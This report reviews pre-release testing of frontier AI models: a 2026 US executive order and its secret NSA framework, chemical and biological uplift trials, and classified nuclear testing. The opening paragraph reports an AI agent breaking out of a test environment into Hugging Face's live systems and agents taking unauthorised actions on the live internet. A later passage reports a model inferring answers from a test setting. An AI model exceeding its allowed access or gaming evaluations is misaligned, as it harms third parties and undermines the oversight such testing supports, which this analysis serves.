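Testing a model with reduced safeguards is more informative but also more dangerous. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI had loosened the agent's cyber safeguards to test how well it could exploit software flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes this incident and a later disclosure by UK AISI that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. An evaluator who receives a model with reduced safeguards therefore also needs a test site that can contain it.

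A short testing period rules out some kinds of study. For the invented attack on a water company, evaluators would need about 60 attempts with the model and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 10 to 30 per cent. If each attempt took one participant two working days, the study would take 240 working days of participants' time. A 30-day period has about 21 working days, so evaluators would have to run at least 12 simulated networks at once from the first day, with every participant already recruited, and would have no time left for analysis. Automated tests fit into a month far more easily because evaluators can run many copies of a model day and night. A short deadline therefore makes it easier to test what the model can do alone than to study how much it helps people.

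The start date of testing also matters. If evaluators get the model early, the developer has time to fix what they find, but later training may change the model and make the results outdated. Testing just before release covers something very close to the product but leaves the developer little time to respond.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other offices.

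One classified benchmarking process assesses AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

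The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

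The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before trusted partners get the model, although many news reports describe it as 30 days before public release. If the government received a model on 1 March, trusted partners could have it on 31 March and the public some weeks after that. The government could presumably keep testing during those weeks if the developer agreed, though the order doesn't provide for it.

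Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. Biological, chemical and nuclear risks are left to CAISI's agreements and the developers' own policies.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) also quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly.

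Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Hogue-Spears says voluntary review is the most the president can do without Congress, because existing national security law offers no obvious basis for making companies submit their models.

Critics dispute whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a company can decline the programme but not the label, which the NSA assigns using a test the company can't see or contest. Within weeks of the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's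 *What Should Be Done* (2026) both argue from these two cases that no developer will now feel free to refuse a request. OpenAI complied but said it didn't want such government vetting of access to become permanent practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Hogue-Spears and the critics could all be right. The order doesn't let the government force a company to hand over a model, but the government used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. A company that fears the same treatment has a strong reason to submit its models voluntarily.

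### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework. It didn't release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies the day after the announcement.

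Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios, in *Scoop*, that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

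If this account is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. "National security risks" could cover much more than cyberattack, the only capability that section 3 mentions. The framework also excludes open-weight models, which the order doesn't.

The exclusion fits the administration's wider policy of promoting American open models, because a review that slowed their release would work against it. On the day of the meetings, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said that the government wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. According to Nextgov/FCW, the administration argues that open models lower costs, support academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside company.

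Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend from a testing standpoint, though, because they need testing before release more than closed models with the same abilities. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and attackers can examine them as soon as independent researchers can. The exclusion matters less for Chinese models, whose developers probably would not have given the NSA early access anyway. It also matters less while open models remain behind the best closed ones.

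It is also unclear how far the programme has got. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading developers. Defense One points out that he didn't name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, and that his comments didn't establish that the programme was fully operating.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The latest confirmation is from 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for access to most of the leading models.

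On 2 November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the president's new AI task force did not include CISA, although the executive order gives that agency a part in designing the tests. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would also serve as interim head of the cyber office. The NSA's director must consult the head of that office about the threshold, so one of the views from outside the NSA will now come from another intelligence official.

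### The dispute over secrecy

There is a good case for keeping the test tasks secret, because published tasks could show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. Those reasons don't apply to most of the rules around the tests, such as who can become a trusted partner, how long a review may last and how a company can challenge a decision. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it doesn't require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

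The administration hasn't explained its choice. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else. Cairncross did explain why he preferred flexible arrangements to regulation, arguing that AI moves so fast that any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, and that they would strangle innovation. That is an argument for rules that officials can change quickly, but they could still publish each new version.

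Some critics worry that smaller developers have to guess what the framework says, while competitors that have read it can plan their releases around it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published. Others fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

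On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over the undisclosed framework. The article also reported criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

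CAISI still published some results after the reported order. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July, and the site also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. So either the order was narrower than a complete ban or officials made exceptions. Both reports concern Chinese models, and neither discloses anything an American developer shared in confidence.

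CAISI may also have narrowed what it publishes on Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports in August that CAISI had stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship and had removed documents about its testing agreements. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Independent assessment of the NSA's decisions

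The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. If it missed a kind of attack that a new model was unusually good at, the NSA would not label the model as covered, and the developer would have no official reason to offer it for review.

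The order's text is less clear than the objection suggests. The director's "determination" in section 3 most directly refers to the threshold, and the order doesn't specify who applies that threshold to each model. But it doesn't assign that job to anyone else, and Defense One also takes it to be the director's. Several offices are reportedly involved in the August framework, which might provide some check, though all of them answer to the president.

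The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that do long-term research for government sponsors. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres to assess the evaluation standards. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

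The proposal deals well with the weakness of hired specialists, because the developer would no longer choose or pay the assessor. It would do less to make assessors independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of these centres and would choose which ones took part, and the NSA belongs to the same department. A centre might report a technical mistake in the benchmark but hesitate to accuse its sponsor of favouring a company. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time could be a problem if the centres had to assess every model within the 30 days. If they reviewed the benchmark and threshold in advance instead, they could catch design errors without using any of the testing period.

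## Testing for help with chemical and biological weapons

Testers can't let anyone try to make a chemical or biological weapon to find out whether a model would help, so they use substitutes. These range from exam questions that a computer can mark in hours to trials in which untrained people spend weeks doing harmless work in a real laboratory.

| Test | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
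|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and troubleshooting questions | What the model knows, including practical advice | Expensive to write, cheap to repeat | Whether a user could ask the right question or act on the answer |
| Planning tasks graded by experts | Whether a plan is complete and accurate on paper | Many hours of scarce experts' time | Whether the plan would work |
| Red-teaming by specialists | The most dangerous help a skilled person can get out of the model | Specialists' time | How much the model adds for a typical user |
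| Controlled trials on written tasks | How much better people do on paper with the model | Dozens or hundreds of participants, plus graders | Hands-on skill, materials and equipment |
| Controlled trials in a laboratory | How much better people do at physical work | A laboratory, months of preparation and about $2 million for a large trial | Trained users, newer models and the difficulty of joining the steps together |

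### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, tests background knowledge and leaves out anything its creators thought too sensitive to publish. Newer tests are closer to laboratory practice. For the Virology Capabilities Test, experts wrote questions that each describe a problem with an experiment and list four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Random guessing on a question with six statements would succeed about once in 64 tries.

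Leading models now score well above human experts on several of these tests.

| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (second version) | 21% | 56% | 58% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | below 31% | 61% | 66% |
| World-Class Biology | below 14% | 48% | 62% |

The expert and open-weight figures come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's new model with 12 other open-weight models. The Astra figures, published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tested the model before release. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because SecureBio left out questions that Astra refused to answer, and Reflection used only the virology questions without images. Even so, the gap on the virology test is small enough to suggest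 that anyone can already download most of the knowledge it measures.

High scores have made these tests less useful for ruling out danger. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that developers could once be reassured when a model scored below the experts. A score above the experts' removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million. Repeating a benchmark on a new model costs far less, but models often outscore the experts within months of a benchmark's publication.

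OpenAI has run into the same problem. It built a set of 156 troubleshooting questions from 52 laboratory procedures that aren't available online. Astra scored 48 per cent, against 36 per cent for an expert at the 80th percentile, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test. To check for its higher, "Critical" level of biological capability, the company now uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of real experiments, three of them unpublished. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. When predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

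These harder tests leave more room to measure improvement, but their thresholds are provisional. OpenAI based the three new thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. Nobody has established what score would show that a model could make a real difference to an attacker. Hard tests can also have simple flaws. OpenAI retired an earlier test partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many correct answers to look for.

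### Planning tasks and specialist red-teaming

Planning tasks require a longer piece of work, such as a full laboratory plan, which experts grade for accuracy and completeness. Grading takes a lot of labour. In the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study of weapons planning, Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations rate each plan, and added more raters when the ratings differed widely. The study needed 67 experts in all.

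Using models as graders is cheaper but creates its own problems. Reflection AI had three models grade the free-form answers in World-Class Biology by majority vote. Versions of all three were also being tested, so each helped grade answers from a version of itself.

Red-teaming gives specialists more freedom to follow up a worrying answer, notice a plausible-sounding mistake and judge whether the advice goes beyond what a textbook offers. For example, Astra with its refusals removed gave the first response SecureBio had seen get full marks on one difficult biosecurity task. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the response's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

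Gupta and colleagues say red-teaming is valuable for proving that a dangerous ability exists, but can't measure uplift across a population of users without a comparison group. Red-teaming also depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but placed it below its threshold for novel ones. It called the latter decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

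### What a small trial can show

Tests on small groups leave uplift very uncertain. Suppose 60 untrained people attempt a harmless laboratory task. Thirty have only the internet, and three of them succeed. The other 30 also have a model, and six succeed. The success rate is 10 per cent without the model and 20 per cent with it.

The standard error of the gain measures how much it would typically vary between repeats of the trial. Here it is the square root of (0.1 × 0.9 / 30) + (0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 9.1 percentage points. A simple 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, runs from about −8 to +28 points. The formula is rough when so few people succeed, but more careful methods give a similar range, which includes both no effect and a large one.

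A developer could truthfully report that this trial found no statistically significant uplift, even though the success rate doubled. The testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

### Trials on written tasks

The largest measured gains come from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without models on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison.

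That interval is far from no effect, but it comes from a narrow group of people. Ten participants without science backgrounds did all six question-and-answer sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which a typical novice might lack. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

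Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have. If so, better training or a better interface could increase uplift without any change to the model.

Developers have also run trials in which people write attack plans. In early Anthropic trials, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described as a precaution. Grades give more information than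 a pass or fail, but the size of any effect is very uncertain with groups this small.

Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans. The result is now too old to provide much evidence about current models.

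Reflection's trial of Beam, published in November 2026, instead compared it with Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. Twenty people without science backgrounds, ten using each model, had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous pathogen. Nobody carried out the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of that group's total.

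Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish that, because it had no control group working without a model. It does show that most participants made no progress with either model in five hours. The person who scored 56 is harder to dismiss, since an attack needs only one capable user. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small and that no one tested the plans in a laboratory.

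### Deciding whether uplift crosses a threshold

The framework in the Amazon and Nemesys study defines when a difference between groups counts as "material uplift". Experts rate accuracy, completeness and likely success, and Gupta and colleagues apply two requirements to each of these measures.

The difference must first be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, researchers who test a useless model on 20 measures should expect about one to look significant by chance. The correction divides 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25 per cent level.

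The improvement must also equal at least a tenth of the measure's full range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Both requirements must hold for new plans and for revised ones.

An overall finding of uplift requires three further results. Experts must rate at least 10 per cent of model-assisted plans as having expert-level instruction. The model must give scientific instructions in more than 70 per cent of cases. The researchers detect these instructions by looking for keywords. The experts' average estimate of the chance of success must exceed a level calculated from the record of real attempts.

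The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable participants across the four weapons domains. Experts gave an expert-level rating to 19 per cent of model-assisted plans in biology and 69 per cent in chemistry, but neither domain met the criteria for material uplift. At least 96 per cent of plans in every domain passed the keyword test, so it did not distinguish between the domains.

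Requiring an effect to be both statistically significant and large makes a false alarm unlikely, but a real effect easier to miss. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 1 to 3 per cent would triple the danger, but the rise of 2 percentage points would fall far short of the required 10. This matters particularly for biology, where one of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was only 2.6 per cent even with the model. The model could not have raised that estimate by 10 points, although it could still have met the requirement on other measures, such as the accuracy of the plan.

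Requiring uplift in both writing and revision has a similar effect, because a model that greatly helped people start a plan could pass as safe if it did not improve existing plans. In at least one domain, the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions. Exceeding these thresholds would be strong evidence of uplift in written planning, but falling below them is much weaker evidence of no uplift.

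### Trials in a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first public trials of whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience, who spent about three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five used only the internet, and five used both the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

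On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. If the model made no difference, the group using it would still lead by at least this much about 26 per cent of the time by chance. Everyone who failed could try again, and the paper reports that one more person in each group succeeded. The totals should then be four and two, but the paper gives four and three, so one of its figures for the internet group must be wrong.

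Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden differences between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and describe the result as consistent with uplift. They think trials like this should focus on recording where people get stuck and how the model helps, because large enough groups will rarely be practical. In preparatory sessions, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations can help developers explain a result and see where safeguards might work, but a developer that has set a numerical threshold still needs an estimate of the effect's size.

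Hong, Kleinman and colleagues produced a much better estimate in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

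The main measure was whether people completed all three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

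Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI access would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

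The trial was large but lacked statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is more informative in percentage points. The simple formula from the invented trial puts the difference in success rates between about −9 and +6 points. This range is rough because there were so few successes, but it is hard to reconcile with a gain of 15 points or more.

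Many specialists had expected a gain of that size. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 per cent success with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

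The results changed people's views of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent when they were asked to imagine that a later trial found a fivefold uplift. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks in these figures.

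### Whether written tests overstate the danger

Novices in the written trial did about four times better with models. In the laboratory trial, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, and the true effect could have been zero. Both trials used leading models from around the same period. A common explanation is that hands-on skill is the main barrier and a written answer teaches little of it. Romero-Severson and colleagues designed their study around this idea. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

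Some of Hong and colleagues' observations support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

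But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells takes careful technique, and the researchers expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. The models' clearest failures were in helping people assemble DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were factual errors, which a more accurate model could avoid without teaching anyone better technique.

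The participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image. This suggests that a determined attacker could get more help than the average participant did. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which counts against the idea that participants just needed to ask more questions. Better questions might still have helped.

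Unlike a novice, a trained biologist already has the hands-on skill and may lack only the knowledge or the plan. According to the review, specialists are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. For these users, a written test may be a reasonable guide to danger. METR notes that the laboratory trial directly addressed only novices, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Such trials would be harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

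Laboratory trials can overstate danger too. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work and let people attempt the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment and make the steps work together. So a high success rate among people using models in a future trial wouldn't show that novices could build a weapon.

On balance, the evidence suggests that written tests overstate how much models from 2025 help novices in practice. It is much less clear that this holds for trained people or for current models. Anthropic judges that its Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology.

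### Keeping up with new models

Citing the *International AI Safety Report* and other works, Hong and colleagues write that few researchers had studied whether models with high benchmark scores help people perform better in a physical laboratory. Their trial partly filled this gap for one set of models, but developers released new ones before it ended. GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later.

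Tests like this rarely inform a release decision because they take too long, according to METR's account, written by one of the trial's researchers. A developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took a team of four more than a year, including task design, ethics approval and recruitment. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimate for LAB-Bench, and the author thinks a shortage of people who can organise such work is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to the same trial would be fairly cheap.

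METR proposes running a large laboratory trial about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory, and developers could tighten safeguards if a trial showed that a model helped more than expected. Tightening safeguards later wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because people would already have downloaded it. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials could be more useful if they finish before the weights are public.

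Comparing results between developers is also difficult. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and its creators found that no single model report met all its criteria, according to Gupta and colleagues. Without knowing how long participants worked, which safeguards were active or how graders scored the plans, a reader can't tell whether two results differ because of the models or the tests.

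### The thinner evidence on chemical weapons

The two laboratory trials, the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, and OpenAI's new prediction tests all involved biology. Chemistry has had much less attention, even though Anthropic and OpenAI each use a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

Reflection AI's report describes more testing for biology than for chemistry. For biology, the company used four knowledge tests, two sets of agent tasks, a refusal test and the trial with 20 people. For chemistry, the only capability test described in detail is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 408 multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent, and the 13 open-weight models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, which Reflection AI considers a sign of limited capability.

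That score may understate Beam's knowledge of chemistry. The models could reason at length before answering in the biology tests, but in the chemistry test the researchers measured only which answer letter each model rated most likely to come next, without letting it reason first. This is the benchmark's standard method and allows a consistent comparison, but a real user would let the model reason. Rerunning the questions with reasoning switched on would check for this and take little compute.

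The Amazon and Nemesys study provides some of the best public evidence on chemical planning, with 137 participants in that domain. The model didn't meet the study's criteria for material uplift, but people who revised their plans with it improved the operational side, such as avoiding detection, by nearly enough to count. Expert-level ratings were also more than three times as common in chemistry as in biology. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test each domain separately, so the modest effects in the biology laboratory are a poor basis for assuming that chemical uplift is modest too.

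Specialist review of chemical risk can also be limited, as it was for Claude Mythos 5.1. A chemical version of the laboratory trial could conceivably have novices try to make and purify a harmless compound, with and without a model, while supervisors watched for accidents. Until someone runs such a trial, developers will judge a model's chemical risk mostly from exam questions, written plans and the opinions of a few specialists.

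## Testing for help with nuclear and radiological weapons

A private organisation such as SecureBio can write hard biology questions, put them to an unreleased model and mark the answers itself. Nobody outside government can do this with the hardest questions about nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are classified. If a model produced a detailed account of how a warhead works, its developer could not lawfully check the account without government help.

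A nuclear weapon explodes by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, while a radiological weapon harms people with radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Secrecy mainly hinders testing models for help with nuclear weapons, because the law protects the design of those weapons most strictly.

### Information that is secret from the start

In the United States, information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies no matter who produced the information or whether they ever saw a classified document. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified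 his work.

It is a crime to communicate or receive restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. The government did this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written it from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction.

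Language models are good at combining scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a model's answer the way a court treated Morland's article in 1979, although that ruling doesn't bind other courts. They also think developers would struggle to plead ignorance. The judge in the *Progressive* case largely took the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm. Several AI companies have also publicly warned that their models might one day help with nuclear weapons.

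The legal position may depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only some answers would be restricted data. An open-weight model has no reliable filter, so if anyone could retrieve weapons information from its weights, the weights might be restricted data as soon as training put the information there. This is another reason to test open-weight models before release, although the White House's August framework reportedly leaves them out.

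The rule also hinders ordinary testing. An accurate answer key on weapon design would probably be restricted data, even if a company's staff had worked it out from textbooks. Testers who removed a model's safeguards and tried to get its best answer might create restricted data on the company's own computers without being able to recognise it.

### How a classified test works

Developers can avoid much of this problem by letting government specialists question the models. The main partner in the United States is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department also takes part in the TRAINS Taskforce.

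The developer first places a copy of the model in a secure government setting. Specialists who know the real answers then question it and look for ways that someone could misuse it. Afterwards, the developer receives a conclusion, or a list of warning signs, that people without a security clearance can read. It doesn't receive the facts behind the conclusion.

Anthropic and the NNSA began working this way in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic prepared the model through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed that no leading model had been used in a top secret environment before. In October 2024, six months after the pilot began, President Biden called on the Energy Department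 and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

Anthropic didn't publish the pilot's findings, so outsiders can't tell how well either model did. It told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Even the developer learns less than it would from a biology test. If the specialists say only that a model is worrying, its developer can't tell whether one answer or fifty worried them, and so has little idea what to fix.

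Access to the specialists is another limitation. Zhang and Henderson suspect that private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will need a clear procedure as their models improve. They want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and to tell developers how to test for them.

### The nuclear classifier

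After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier for nuclear conversations.

Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because the NNSA couldn't share everything it knew and Anthropic didn't want to hand over users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts (according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples supplied by the NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the harmful and harmless labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier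 and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic concludes that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between caution and permissiveness.

Anthropic's percentages also give a rough breakdown of the test set. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and made no other errors. Its overall error rate was 3.8 per cent, so harmful prompts made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73 per cent, of the set. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

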